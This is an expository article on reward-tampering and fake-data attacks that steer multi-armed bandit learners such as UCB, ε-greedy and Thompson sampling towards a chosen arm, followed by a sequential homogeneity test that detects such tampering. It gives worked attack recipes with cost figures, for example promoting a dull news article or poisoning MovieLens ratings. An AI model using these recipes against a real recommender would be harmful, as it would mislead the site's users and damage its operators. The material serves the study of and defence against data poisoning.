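# Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits and Their Detection

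## The bandit problem and the attacker

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an algorithm called the learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward for that option, but not what the others would have given. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because the learner is like a gambler choosing among machines with unknown payouts. Thompson studied the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, and *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) lists advertising, website design and the routing of network traffic as later uses. Since 2018, researchers have studied what happens when someone tampers with the rewards. An attacker who alters a small share of them can make standard learners choose a bad option almost all the time. Whether the learner could detect this from the rewards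 it receives is a statistical question whose answer depends on how the learner explores and what the attacker may change.

### Arms, gaps and regret

Suppose a news site has N articles and room for one at the top of its page. Each article is an arm, and showing article i to a visitor is a pull of arm i. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. Each arm has a fixed reward distribution with an unknown mean μ_i (here, the click rate), and its rewards are independent draws from that distribution. Real click rates drift over the day, so a detection test that assumes fixed distributions and treats any change in an arm's rewards as tampering can raise false alarms.

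The gap between two arms is the difference between their means. Suppose the best article has a click rate of 0.15 and a dull one 0.05, a gap of 0.10. Over a horizon of T rounds, the usual yardstick for a learner is its pseudo-regret, the expected reward that it loses by not pulling the best arm every time:

R_T = Σ_i Δ_i · E[N_i(T)]

Here Δ_i is the gap between the best arm and arm i, and N_i(T) is the number of pulls of arm i in T rounds. The site loses 1,000 clicks on average if it displays the dull article 10,000 times. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its loss per visitor shrinks towards zero.

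### How far an average can stray

The learner knows the arms only through averages of noisy rewards, so everything depends on how far such an average can lie from the true mean. Most of the attack literature assumes sub-Gaussian noise. A reward X with mean μ is σ-sub-Gaussian if

E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(σ²λ²/2) for every real λ,

which means, roughly, that large deviations are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any reward between 0 and 1 satisfies the condition with σ = 1/2, so clicks do. For the average of n independent rewards the condition yields the tail bound

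P(|average − μ| > x) ≤ 2 exp(−n x² / (2σ²)).

Let x be 0.05, half the gap between the two articles. After 100 displays the bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. After 1,000 displays it is about 1.3 percent, and after 2,000 it is below one in ten thousand. Halving x quadruples the number of displays needed for the same bound. The bound assumes that the number of displays is fixed in advance, so a learner that checks its averages after every round needs a somewhat wider margin, given by the confidence radius β(n,δ).

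### Two learners and their logarithm

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced the rule UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound") for rewards between 0 and 1. The version in the attack literature covers sub-Gaussian rewards. It pulls every arm once, and from then on pulls in round t the arm with the largest index

μ̂_i(t−1) + 3σ√(log t / N_i(t−1)),

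where μ̂_i is the average observed reward of arm i. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for an arm with few pulls and shrinks as the pulls accumulate.

UCB1 rarely pulls a poor arm. It shows the dull article in round t only if the best article's index has fallen below its true click rate, the dull article's average exceeds its own true rate by more than its bonus, or the dull article's bonus is still larger than half the gap. The tail bound makes the first two conditions rare. For any given number of displays, each has probability at most t^−4.5, and the sum over all possible numbers of displays and all rounds is a small constant. The bonus drops below half the gap once the article has had 36σ² log T / Δ² displays. With σ = 1/2 and a gap of 0.10, this is 900 log T, or about 12,400 displays among a million visitors. With ten million visitors, the figure is only about 14,500.

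Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that if a learner does well on every bandit problem of this kind, the number of times it pulls each inferior arm must grow at least logarithmically with T. For the two articles, their formula gives a lower bound of roughly 20 log T displays of the worse article in the long run. This is far below the upper bound of 900 log T, but both grow logarithmically.

The cruder ε-greedy rule picks an arm uniformly at random with probability ε_t in round t, and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average so far. With a constant ε, regret grows in proportion to T. At ε = 0.1, for example, about 100,000 of a million visitors see a random article. Auer and colleagues showed that decreasing ε_t in proportion to 1/t avoids this linear growth. If ε_t = min{1, cN/t}, each arm receives random pulls at an average rate of c/t per round, which add up to about c log T. The guarantee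 holds only if c is large compared with 1/Δ², so choosing c requires some idea of the smallest gap in advance. With ten articles, a smallest gap of 0.10 and c = 600, each article gets about 3,700 random displays in a million rounds. Outside the random rounds, the learner shows a dull article only when its average happens to be the highest, which soon becomes rare.

Once an article looks poor, the number of times the learner shows it grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so an attacker can keep it looking poor by changing very few rewards.

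### The attacker between environment and learner

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, placed an attacker between the environment and the learner. In round t the learner chooses an arm I_t and the environment draws the clean reward r_t^0. The attacker sees both, picks a number α_t, and passes on

r_t = r_t^0 − α_t.

A positive α_t lowers the reward, and α_t = 0 leaves it unchanged. Like the learner, the attacker does not know the means μ_i, but it keeps a record of the clean rewards, which the learner never sees. An attacker can hold this position in practice because large sites choose articles, collect clicks and update their policy in separate modules. Jun and colleagues point out that an attacker could tamper with the data where the system joins a click to the article shown, or where it sends the joined records on for the update.

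The attacker wants the learner to pull a target arm K, which is not the best arm. The attack cost is the sum of the absolute changes, C(T) = Σ_t |α_t|. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) defines an attack as successful if the learner pulls the target arm T − o(T) times at a cost of o(T). Here o(T) is a quantity whose ratio to T goes to zero, such as log T or √T. So the share of visitors who see the target article approaches 100 percent, while the average change per visitor approaches zero. If the target is the dull article, the site loses close to 100,000 clicks per million visitors.

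Success is defined for large T, so an attack with a cost of 1,000 log T meets the definition, even though with ten thousand visitors this is a total change of more than 9,000, nearly one full click per visitor. Cost measures the total size of the changes, not their number, so a single change of 50 has the same cost as fifty changes of 1, although the two can give very different results in a test.

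### What the attacker sees and may change

The reward attack is one of several threat models. They differ in what the attacker knows when acting and in what lies within reach.

| Threat model | Known when the attacker acts | Open to change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward attack | The arm just pulled and its clean reward | That reward, by any amount | Sum of the absolute changes |
| Corruption | The clean rewards of all arms and the learner's choice probabilities, but not the arm drawn | Any arm's reward, within [0,1] | Largest change to any arm in each round, summed over rounds |
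| Action manipulation | The arm just chosen and all past rewards | The arm; the reward is then a genuine draw from the substitute | Number of rounds with a swap |
| Fake data injection | The history so far | Nothing genuine; the attacker adds valid records for any arm | Number of added records |
| Warm-start injection | The stored log before deployment and the learner's policy | As for fake data, but only in that log | Number of added records |

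What matters most is whether the attacker acts before or after seeing which arm the learner draws. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris and colleagues, 2018), the adversary fixes its changes before the draw, and *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses the same model. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compares how much corruption the same damage requires in the two settings. An attacker who sees the arm first can corrupt just the rounds in which the learner pulls the best arm, so the total corruption may be as low as order log T. An adversary who must commit beforehand has to corrupt the best arm's reward in every round, which takes a total of order T. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026)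 describes how a strong adversary, who sees the arm first, can make full use of this selectivity. It leaves most rounds unchanged and corrupts only those in which the learner happens to draw a rarely sampled arm, whose reward then carries a large weight in the estimate.

The comparison assumes that the learner randomises. UCB1 chooses its next arm deterministically from the history, so an adversary who knows the learner's choice probabilities already knows the arm. Committing before the learner picks an arm therefore handicaps the adversary in ε-greedy's random rounds, but hardly at all against UCB1.

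The size of each change may also be restricted. Jun and colleagues let α_t be any real number, but a click record of −3 would reveal the attack without any statistical test. If rewards must stay valid, the attacker of the news site can only erase or invent clicks, each of which adds 1 to the total corruption. To lower the best article's observed rate from 0.15 to 0.05, the attacker must erase two thirds of its clicks. If the target's own rate were zero, erasing clicks could never push a rival's rate below it.

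Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, studied an attacker who swaps the arm the learner chose for another, without altering the reward that arm returns. For example, the learner chooses article 3, the visitor sees article 7, and the learner records the reward under article 3. Because the attacker can't set rewards directly, every substitute reward comes from a real arm. If the target is the worst arm, no substitution can make the others look worse than it. Liu and Lai prove that in this case an attacker using only a logarithmic number of swaps cannot make UCB pull the target in all but a logarithmic number of rounds.

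Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, argue that the reward attack is unrealistic because an attacker cannot overwrite the ratings of thousands of real customers every round, but can register fake accounts. Their attacker adds invented records, each with a valid reward, and the learner counts each one as a real pull. The standard model therefore overstates the attacker's access to real feedback. It also understates the attacker's choice of arms, since a fake user can rate an article that the site never showed. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, restrict this attacker to the stored data that a site uses to start its learner before deployment. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied a related offline case, in which the attacker changes collected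 rewards before the learner's next periodic update.

The objection is strong for ratings and reviews but weaker for an intruder inside the site's own data pipeline, the case Jun and colleagues had in mind. The reward attack is also the natural hard case for a defender, because a test that catches an attacker with that much freedom does not depend on the attacker being clumsy or poorly placed.

### False alarms, missed attacks and what the learner lacks

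A detection method is a hypothesis test that the learner repeats as the rewards arrive. In their study of stealthy attacks, Wang and colleagues define the null hypothesis at time t as no attack having occurred up to then, and the alternative as an attack having occurred. The test makes a type-I error, or false alarm, if it raises an alarm when no reward was changed, and a type-II error, or missed attack, if it raises no alarm when some rewards were changed.

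False alarms are the more immediate worry because the test runs repeatedly. A test with a 1 percent false alarm rate, run after each of a million rounds without an attack, will wrongly reject the null hypothesis in 10,000 rounds on average. A useful guarantee therefore limits the probability of any false alarm over the whole horizon to at most δ. This guarantee requires assumptions only about clean rewards. Limiting missed attacks also requires assumptions about the attacker, because no test can detect a single reward lowered by 0.001. Such a small change does not harm the site, so it is sensible to require only that the test catch attacks that succeed.

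A bandit learner is less able to detect tampering than an analyst who has a full data set. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence, 2015) describes the setting as one of partial information, in which the learner observes only the payoff of the arm it selects. When clicks on one article fall, a website cannot look up what the other articles would have earned from the same visitors, so it cannot easily tell a slow hour from a tampered record.

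The number of rewards recorded for an article also depends on the rewards themselves. If the site had recorded every visitor's response to every article, it would have a million rewards for each, and by the tail bound each average would lie within about 0.0014 of the true click rate with 95 percent probability. For an article displayed 12,400 times, the margin would be about 0.012, nearly nine times as wide, even if the number of displays had been fixed in advance. But that number depended on earlier rewards, and the attacker gains most from this dependence. Lowering an article's rewards makes the learner show it less, which leaves less data that could expose the attack. In a fixed data set, altering the values does not change the number of records.

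Even a full data set may not reveal an attack. If the attacker lowers every reward from an arm by the same amount, the rewards can look exactly like an unaltered sample from an arm with a lower mean. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of the false mean more precise.

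## How changed rewards redirect a bandit learner

Lowering every reward from an arm by the same amount is also the simplest way to take over a learner, provided that the attacker knows the true means. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack. Whenever the learner pulls an arm i other than the target arm K, the attacker subtracts

max{μ_i − μ_K + m, 0},

where m is a positive margin. The target's own rewards pass unchanged. Every arm that was better than the target now appears worse than it by m, so the learner faces an ordinary bandit problem in which K is the best arm. A good learner solves that problem: it pulls K almost always and each other arm O(log T) times. The attacker pays only for those other pulls, so the attack cost is O(log T) as well. The attacker doesn't even need to know which algorithm the learner runs.

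Suppose the attacker of the news site wants to promote the dull article (click rate 0.05) over the best one (0.15). This example ignores the requirement that a click record be 0 or 1. With a margin of m = 0.10, the attacker subtracts 0.20 from every reward of the best article. UCB1 then displays that article at most about 12,400 times among a million visitors, so the attacker changes the rewards by at most about 2,500 in total. A smaller margin requires a larger total change, because the learner needs more displays to tell the two articles apart. With m = 0.05, the bound on the total change rises to about 7,500.

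The attacker could instead add 0.20 to every reward of the dull article. This would produce the same gap for the learner, but the attacker would have to change the reward every time the target is displayed, which is at least 987,000 times, and the changes would total more than 197,000. When an attacker raises the target's rewards, the total change always grows linearly with T, because a successful attack makes the learner pull the target T − o(T) times and each pull needs a change.

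An attacker who does not know the arms' means can guess a constant A and subtract it from every non-target reward. Jun and colleagues prove that this attack succeeds if and only if A exceeds the largest gap between another arm's mean and the target's. They tested it on two arms with means 1 and 0 and noise of standard deviation 0.1. With A = 1.2, the better arm appeared to have a mean of −0.2, and the learner pulled the target in nearly all of 10,000 rounds. With A = 0.8, it appeared to have a mean of 0.2, and the attack failed. A failed attack also requires a large total change to the rewards, because the learner keeps pulling the better arm and the attacker subtracts 0.8 each time. Guessing too high is safer, but against ε-greedy, whose random pulls do not depend on the rewards, the total change grows in proportion to A. Liu and Shroff's *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* allows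 a separate constant for each arm, which must exceed that arm's gap.

### Attacks without knowledge of the means

Jun and colleagues' main result is that the attacker does not have to guess. It sees the clean rewards, so it can keep a clean mean for every arm and calculate how far that mean may lie from the truth. Their confidence radius is

β(n,δ) = √( (2σ²/n) · log(π²Nn² / (3δ)) ),

where N is the number of arms. It follows from the tail bound for sub-Gaussian averages. The radius limits the probability of an error for one arm after n pulls to 6δ/(π²n²N), and these probabilities add up to δ over all arms and all n. With probability at least 1 − δ, every clean mean therefore stays within its radius at all times.

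Against ε-greedy, the attacker waits until the learner pulls a non-target arm i and then lowers the reward just enough to ensure that

μ̂_i(t) ≤ μ̂_K(t) − 2β(N_K(t),δ).

The margin of two radii allows for a later drop in the target's average reward. The attacker never changes the target's rewards, so their average is at most one radius above the true mean now and at most one radius below it later. The average therefore cannot fall by more than 2β, so it stays above arm i's average until the next pull of arm i, when the attacker restores the margin. As a result, the learner pulls the target in every round except those in which it picks an arm at random.

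The number of random rounds thus determines both the success and the cost of the attack. With high probability the target gets at least

T − S − √(3S log(N/δ))

pulls, where S is the sum of the exploration probabilities ε_t. The average change per pull of arm i is at most its gap to the target plus β(N_i,δ) + 3β(N_K,δ). For the usual ε_t = cN/t, the total cost is of order (Σ_i Δ_iK) log T + σN√(log T), up to log log factors, where the sum covers the arms better than the target. For large T the first term dominates, and it has the same order as the cost of the oracle attack.

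UCB needs a further margin, because the bonus of a neglected arm keeps growing. The attacker leaves the first N rounds alone, in which the learner tries every arm once, and afterwards keeps

μ̂_i(t) ≤ μ̂_K(t−1) − 2β(N_K(t−1),δ) − Δ_0

after each pull of a non-target arm, for some Δ_0 > 0 of its choice. The learner returns to arm i only when the arm's bonus, 3σ√(log t / N_i), exceeds Δ_0. Solving for N_i gives at most

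2 + 9σ² log T / Δ_0²

pulls per non-target arm, with probability at least 1 − δ. For σ = 0.1, Δ_0 = 0.1 and T = 10,000, this is about 85. If there are two arms with a gap of 0.1, the target gets at least 9,915 of the 10,000 rounds, and for δ = 0.05 the theorem limits the total cost to about 36. Doubling Δ_0 makes each change larger but reduces the limits to 23 pulls and a cost of about 16. The gain runs out when Δ_0 reaches roughly σ√(log T), since by then the other arms get hardly any pulls.

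In simulations with two arms, an ε-greedy learner pulled the target arm 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds under attack, and 6 times without it. The gap between the arms' mean rewards was 0.1, and the reward noise was σ = 0.1. A UCB learner under attack pulled the target in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 pulls without an attack. The total change the attacker made to the rewards grew in proportion to log t for ε-greedy. For UCB, it jumped near the start and then grew slowly.

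The worked case explains the jump. After one pull of the target, β(1,0.05) is about 0.31, so the attacker must keep arm 1's average 0.72 below the target's. Suppose the target's mean is 0, arm 1's is 0.10, and the early rewards equal these means. Arm 1's first reward passes unchanged. When arm 1 is pulled again, the attacker must bring the average of its two rewards down to −0.72, so it subtracts about 1.65, more than sixteen times σ. Arm 1's bonus then needs more than 100,000 rounds to make up the difference. In the example's 10,000 rounds, the attacker therefore changes only one reward and arm 1 is pulled twice, while the theorem allows 85 pulls.

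Both attacks depend on knowing how the learner chooses. Liu and Shroff removed this requirement with an attack that estimates the constant as it goes. On each pull of a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts

max{μ̂⁰_i − μ̂⁰_K + β(N_i,δ) + β(N_K,δ), 0},

where μ̂⁰ denotes a clean mean. This is an upper bound on the true gap, and it tightens as the rewards accumulate. Liu and Shroff prove a cost of O(log T) against any learner whose regret is logarithmic with high probability. In their simulations over 100,000 rounds, the attack cost slightly more than Jun and colleagues' attack on ε-greedy and much more than their attack on UCB. A likely reason is that the target's apparent lead shrinks along with the radii, so UCB keeps returning to the other arm to check.

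The attack also worked on Thompson sampling, a learner that draws a plausible mean for each arm from a probability distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The same three learners were vulnerable when the attacker instead edited a stored batch of 1,000 rewards from five arms before the next update. All 1,000 attack trials succeeded. The changes were small relative to the original rewards when both were measured by the square root of the sum of squares: less than 10 percent for ε-greedy, 5 percent for Thompson sampling and 2 percent for UCB.

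### How little an attack can cost

An attacker can control UCB with close to the smallest possible total change to rewards by making one large change to each non-target arm. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, points out that an attacker who knows T can lower each such arm's first reward to slightly more than 3σ√(log T) below the target's. An arm pulled once can have a bonus of at most 3σ√(log T) by round T, so with high probability the learner never pulls it again. For σ = 0.1, the required distance is 0.91 at 10,000 rounds and only 1.20 at ten million. Jun and colleagues had already kept the total change to order Nσ√(log T) for a known horizon by letting Δ_0 grow with √(log T), but left open whether an attacker who doesn't know the horizon could do as well.

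Zuo's attack uses a margin that grows with every pull of a non-target arm. After the n-th pull of arm i, the attacker keeps that arm's average reward 2β(N_K,δ) + 3σ·1.1ⁿ below the target's. The margin grows exponentially in n while the exploration bonus grows only as √(log t), so the arm is pulled at most O(log log T) times, which works out to at most 12 pulls in 10,000 rounds and 15 in ten million. Up to log log factors, the total attack cost is of order Nσ√(log T) plus the sum of the gaps.

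No attack on UCB can do much better. For the learner to keep choosing the target in late rounds, arm 1's index must be below the target's. If arm 1 has been pulled n times, the attacker must therefore lower its average reward by roughly the gap Δ_1K plus 3σ√(log T / n), which means reducing the sum of its n rewards by n times that amount. This total reduction is smallest when n is small, and even then it is of order Δ_1K + σ√(log T).

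ε-greedy with ε_t = cN/t is more expensive to attack, because its random rounds give arm 1 on the order of log T pulls whatever the attacker does. The attacker has to offset the gap on all of them, and Zuo proves a lower bound of order Δ_1K log T, which Jun and colleagues' attack matches. Random exploration does not stop the attack, but it forces the attacker to keep paying. Zuo later extended the √(log T) attack to Thompson sampling, in work that appeared as *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2024).

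### Attacks that keep every reward valid

All of these attacks may need rewards that no real user could produce, such as a click count of −1.55. Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, keep every reward between 0 and 1, and their attacker never sees which arms the learner pulls. It works in three phases:

1. It sets the rewards of all arms to 0.
2. It sets the target's reward to 1 and all others to 0.
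3. It stops.

The first phase makes all arms, including the target, look equally bad, so the learner keeps trying each of them and collects a long run of zeros from the best arm. If the attacker lowered only the other arms' rewards, the learner would abandon those arms after a few pulls, and a handful of later clean rewards could restore their averages. The second phase raises the target's rewards, and after that the learner pulls the best arm too rarely for its average to recover.

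Against UCB, the attack needs O(N log T / μ_K²) corrupted rounds, where a round counts as corrupted if the attacker changes any arm's reward in it. Xu and colleagues tested the attack on two arms with means 0.9 and 0.8 over 50,000 rounds. UCB and Thompson sampling almost entirely stopped pulling the better arm after the first 100 rounds were corrupted, and ε-greedy did so after 300. The target's mean must be fairly high, because the clean rewards in the third phase have to keep it ahead. For the dull article, with a mean of 0.05, 1/μ_K² is 256 times as large as for the target in the experiment.

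Xu and colleagues also study learners that choose arms using only each arm's average reward and number of pulls. Their result covers any such learner that does well on clean rewards, prefers arms with higher averages, and explores poor arms less as their pulls accumulate. They prove that for each of these learners there is a bandit problem on which corrupting o(T) rounds causes regret proportional to T.

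The fake-data attacker of Zeng and colleagues can only add records, so it must outweigh the genuine ones. It waits until a non-target arm has had log T / δ_0² pulls, where δ_0 is a parameter that it chooses, and then adds records with the lowest valid reward, r_min, until the arm's average falls to

ℓ = μ̂_K − 2β(N_K,δ) − 3σδ_0.

By then the arm has so many records that its bonus stays below 3σδ_0 until round T, so the learner does not pull it again. Lowering the average of an arm with N_i pulls from μ̂_i to ℓ takes N_i(μ̂_i − ℓ)/(ℓ − r_min) fake records with reward r_min. For example, if r_min = 0, an arm with 346 pulls and an average of 0.8 needs about 1,040 zeros to reach ℓ = 0.2, but about 5,200 to reach ℓ = 0.05. The number of fake records and the number of non-target pulls are both O(log T).

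The attack is impossible if ℓ is not above r_min. For their theorems, Zeng and colleagues assume that r_min is more than 3β(1,δ) + 3σδ_0 below the target's true mean. Clicks cannot satisfy this assumption with σ = 1/2, because 3β(1,δ) alone then exceeds 3. They add that in practice r_min only needs to be below the target's lower bound at the moment of the injection. Even this condition is hard to meet for an unpopular target. To promote the dull article, the attacker needs δ_0 below 1/30, so with a million visitors it must wait until every other article has been displayed more than 12,400 times. *Beyond Reward Suppression*, the later study of attacks on stored starting data, shows that such an attack can succeed even if the target's mean equals the lowest valid reward.

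For their main experiment, Zeng and colleagues took ten films from the MovieLens ratings, converted the ratings to likes and dislikes, and made the least popular film the target. With δ_0 = 0.2 and a million rounds, UCB chose the target 99.68 percent of the time. The other nine films, at 346 pulls each, account for about the remaining 0.32 percent. When the attacker added the same number of fake records at random times, UCB chose the target 0.02 percent of the time, so the attack depends on adding fake records to an arm before it has many genuine ones. The simulated learner accepted every record unchecked, so the experiment tests the attack's effect but not whether it would escape detection.

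### What each attack leaves in the record

The oracle and constant attacks lower all of an arm's rewards by the same amount from the first pull, so its record looks like that of a worse arm. If the same shift starts late, it shows up as a drift in the arm's average. For example, if an article's first 1,000 rewards average 0.15 and the attacker subtracts 0.20 from each of the next 1,000, the running average drifts from 0.15 to 0.05. An attacker that does not know the arms' means causes a similar drift even when it starts early, because it has to adjust the size of its changes as its estimates improve.

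| Attack | The arm's rewards in order | Observed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle or constant attack | The same shift from the first pull | Settles at a false value |
| Adaptive attack on ε-greedy | One very low reward, then clean ones, then a shift close to the gap | Starts far below the target's and rises towards it |
| Adaptive attack on UCB | One clean reward, one very low one, then clean ones, then a shift close to the gap plus Δ_0 | Plunges, then rises to about Δ_0 below the target's |
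| Estimated constant | A shift that shrinks towards the gap | Rises towards the target's |
| Single change, known horizon | One very low reward and nothing more | A single value |
| Observation-free attack | Zeros, then rare clean rewards; for the target, zeros, ones, then clean rewards | Starts at zero; the target's climbs to its true mean or above |
| Fake data | Hundreds of genuine rewards, then the lowest valid value | Slides from the true mean to below the target's |

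In the worked case on UCB, the first two rewards recorded for arm 1 are 0.10 and −1.55, although the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The attacker leaves the next rewards from the arm unchanged, because the average is already lower than the attacker's condition requires. After about six clean rewards near 0.10, the average is back to −0.10 and the attacker resumes, with changes of about 0.20. The inconsistency becomes easier to see as the learner collects more rewards from the arm, but the attack works by keeping the learner away, and one or two rewards provide little to compare.

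The observation-free attack shows most clearly in the target's record, which is by far the longest. In Xu and colleagues' experiment on UCB, the target received roughly 17 zeros in the first phase and up to 66 ones in the second. By the end of the attack, these rewards average about 0.8, the target's true mean, so the average looks normal. Their order is still suspicious, because an arm that returns 1 four times in five would almost never begin with 17 zeros.

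Zeng and colleagues also designed a version of their attack for systems that might detect a sudden flood of bad reviews. The attacker adds the fake records in small batches, spaced out over time so that the learner never pulls the arm between them. The arm's own record is therefore the same as if the fake records had been added all at once, with the genuine rewards followed by an unbroken run of low ones. The attacker can vary the fake rewards to make the run look more natural, but their average must still be below ℓ, and the closer it is to ℓ, the more fake records the attack needs.

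## The homogeneity test and its false alarms

Several of these attacks move an arm's average further than chance would. A test needs a limit on how far an untampered average can move, and the confidence radius β(n,δ) provides it.

### Deriving the confidence radius

The tail bound limits the probability that the average of n clean rewards is off by x or more to 2 exp(−n x² / (2σ²)). If the learner accepts a probability δ_n of such an error, solving for x gives

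x = √( (2σ²/n) · log(2/δ_n) ).

The learner wants all its averages to be accurate at once, so it must divide a total allowance δ among N arms and every possible number of pulls n = 1, 2, 3, and so on. Equal shares are impossible with infinitely many values of n. Shares that shrink like 1/n² work, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6. With

δ_n = 6δ / (π²Nn²),

the fraction 2/δ_n becomes π²Nn²/(3δ), and x becomes

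β(n,δ) = √( (2σ²/n) · log(π²Nn² / (3δ)) ).

The probability that any clean mean ever deviates by β or more is at most the sum of these shares, which is δ. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues omit the factor of 2 from the two-sided tail bound, but their formula for β includes it, so the omission doesn't affect the result.

The bound sums over n, even though each arm has only one average in any given round, because the learner's own choices decide how many rewards that average contains. If an arm's first rewards are unluckily low, UCB1 pulls it less often and its average stays low, whereas an arm with luckily high first rewards keeps being pulled until its average drifts back towards the true mean. Arms with few pulls therefore have low averages more often than chance alone would produce, and a bound for a fixed n does not account for this. Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Catoni-style confidence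 sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, describe the same failure for ordinary confidence intervals when the data determine when sampling stops.

To see why the sum solves the problem, imagine each arm's rewards are already written on a tape and each pull reads the next entry. For any fixed n, the first n entries are independent draws, so the tail bound applies to their average. The learner only decides how far to read, so a bound that holds for every n at once also holds wherever the learner stops.

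A learner that knows the horizon T could instead divide δ equally among the T possible values of n, which gives the radius √((2σ²/n) log(2NT/δ)). This radius is wider than β for any arm with fewer than about 0.78√T pulls, or 780 pulls when T is one million. An attacked UCB learner usually pulls the non-target arms less often than that, so β is the better choice for these arms, which matter most.

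### Noise and tampering in one average

The observed mean of arm i after n pulls is its clean mean minus the average change:

μ̂_i = μ̂⁰_i − A_i/n,

where A_i is the sum of the attacker's changes α_t on that arm. If C_i is the sum of their absolute values, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|μ̂_i − μ_i| < β(n,δ) + C_i/n

for all arms at all times. The first term covers noise and the second covers tampering. A learner that wants valid intervals despite an attack has to include both, which requires some limit on C_i. A detection test uses only β. Its intervals are sure to be valid only while the rewards are clean, so a contradiction between them is evidence that the second term is not zero.

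The learner doesn't know arm i's true mean μ_i, but it can compare two observed means of that arm from different times. The true mean cancels in their difference, leaving noise plus any shift in the attacker's average change to the rewards, A_i/n. An attacker who subtracts the same amount from every reward keeps A_i/n constant, so the comparison can't detect the attack.

### The test and why it rarely raises a false alarm

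Wang and colleagues' test follows from this comparison. The learner fixes δ before the first round. After each round it takes, for every arm, all the intervals

(μ̂_i − β(n,δ), μ̂_i + β(n,δ))

that it has computed so far, one for each number of pulls n. It raises an alarm if the intervals of some arm have no point in common. The name "homogeneity test" comes from Buishand's 1982 work on rainfall records, where the question was also whether one distribution could have produced a whole series.

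The learner does not need to store all the intervals. A finite set of intervals on a line has a common point exactly when every two of them overlap, so an alarm occurs when two observed means of one arm, after m and n pulls, satisfy

|μ̂_i(m) − μ̂_i(n)| ≥ β(m,δ) + β(n,δ).

Here the number in brackets is the number of pulls. To find such a pair, the learner stores, for each arm, the highest lower end and the lowest upper end of any interval so far. It raises the alarm when an arm's highest lower end reaches or passes its lowest upper end. The learner updates only the arm just pulled, so the test takes a few operations per round, however long the record.

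If nobody has changed a reward, the probability of even one false alarm, on any arm in any round, is at most δ. Every observed mean is then a clean mean, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all clean means stay within β of their true means at all times. When they do, μ_i lies in every interval of arm i, so the intervals have a common point and the test raises no alarm.

This argument holds for any horizon and any rule the learner uses to choose arms, because the sum over n already covers infinitely many pulls. The actual false alarm rate is lower than δ because an alarm requires two intervals that do not overlap, and an interval that narrowly misses the true mean usually still overlaps the others.

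A stricter δ widens the radius only a little once an arm has some data. With two arms and σ = 0.1, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 widens the radius by 34 percent after one pull, from 0.31 to 0.42, but by only 13 percent after 100 pulls. A large operator has good reason to accept the wider radius in exchange for fewer false alarms. If one in a hundred sites is under attack and every attack triggers an alarm, about five in six alarms are false when one in twenty clean sites also triggers one, compared with about one in eleven when only one in a thousand clean sites does.

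### A worked record

In an example with two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, one arm has a true mean of 0.80. The attacker leaves that arm's first four rewards unchanged and subtracts 0.70 from each of the next four.

| Pull | Clean reward | Observed reward | Observed mean | Radius | Highest lower end so far | Lowest upper end so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.850 | 0.312 | 0.538 | 1.162 |
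| 2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.785 | 0.250 | 0.538 | 1.035 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.827 | 0.217 | 0.609 | 1.035 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.820 | 0.196 | 0.624 | 1.016 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.672 | 0.180 | 0.624 | 0.852 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.587 | 0.168 | 0.624 | 0.755 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.510 | 0.158 | 0.624 | 0.668 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.463 | 0.150 | 0.624 | 0.613 |

The test raises the alarm on pull 8, when the lowest upper end of any interval, 0.613, falls below the highest lower end, 0.624. In the pairwise form, the means after four and eight pulls differ by 0.358, which exceeds the sum of their radii, 0.346. The attacker has subtracted 2.80 in total, or 0.35 per pull, which lowers the mean after eight pulls from a clean value of 0.8125 to the observed 0.4625.

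A person reading the record would have become suspicious at pull 5, because a reward of 0.08 is more than seven standard deviations below the average of the first four. The test needs three more pulls because the four clean rewards keep the running average up, but it can detect a long series of small changes, none of which looks odd alone. The learner cannot tell from the alarm which rewards are false, because an attacker who raised the first four would leave the same kind of contradiction.

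A single large change triggers the alarm immediately. In the worked UCB example, the arm's average drops by 0.82 on the second pull, which exceeds the sum of the first two radii, 0.56.

### The same rule in change detection

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value simultaneously. Each arm's intervals with radius β form a confidence sequence. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, use confidence sequences to detect when the distribution behind a stream of data has changed. Their forward detector raises an alarm when the current interval does not overlap with at least one earlier interval. Applied to a single arm's rewards, this detector is the homogeneity test, and their proof of the false alarm bound is the same.

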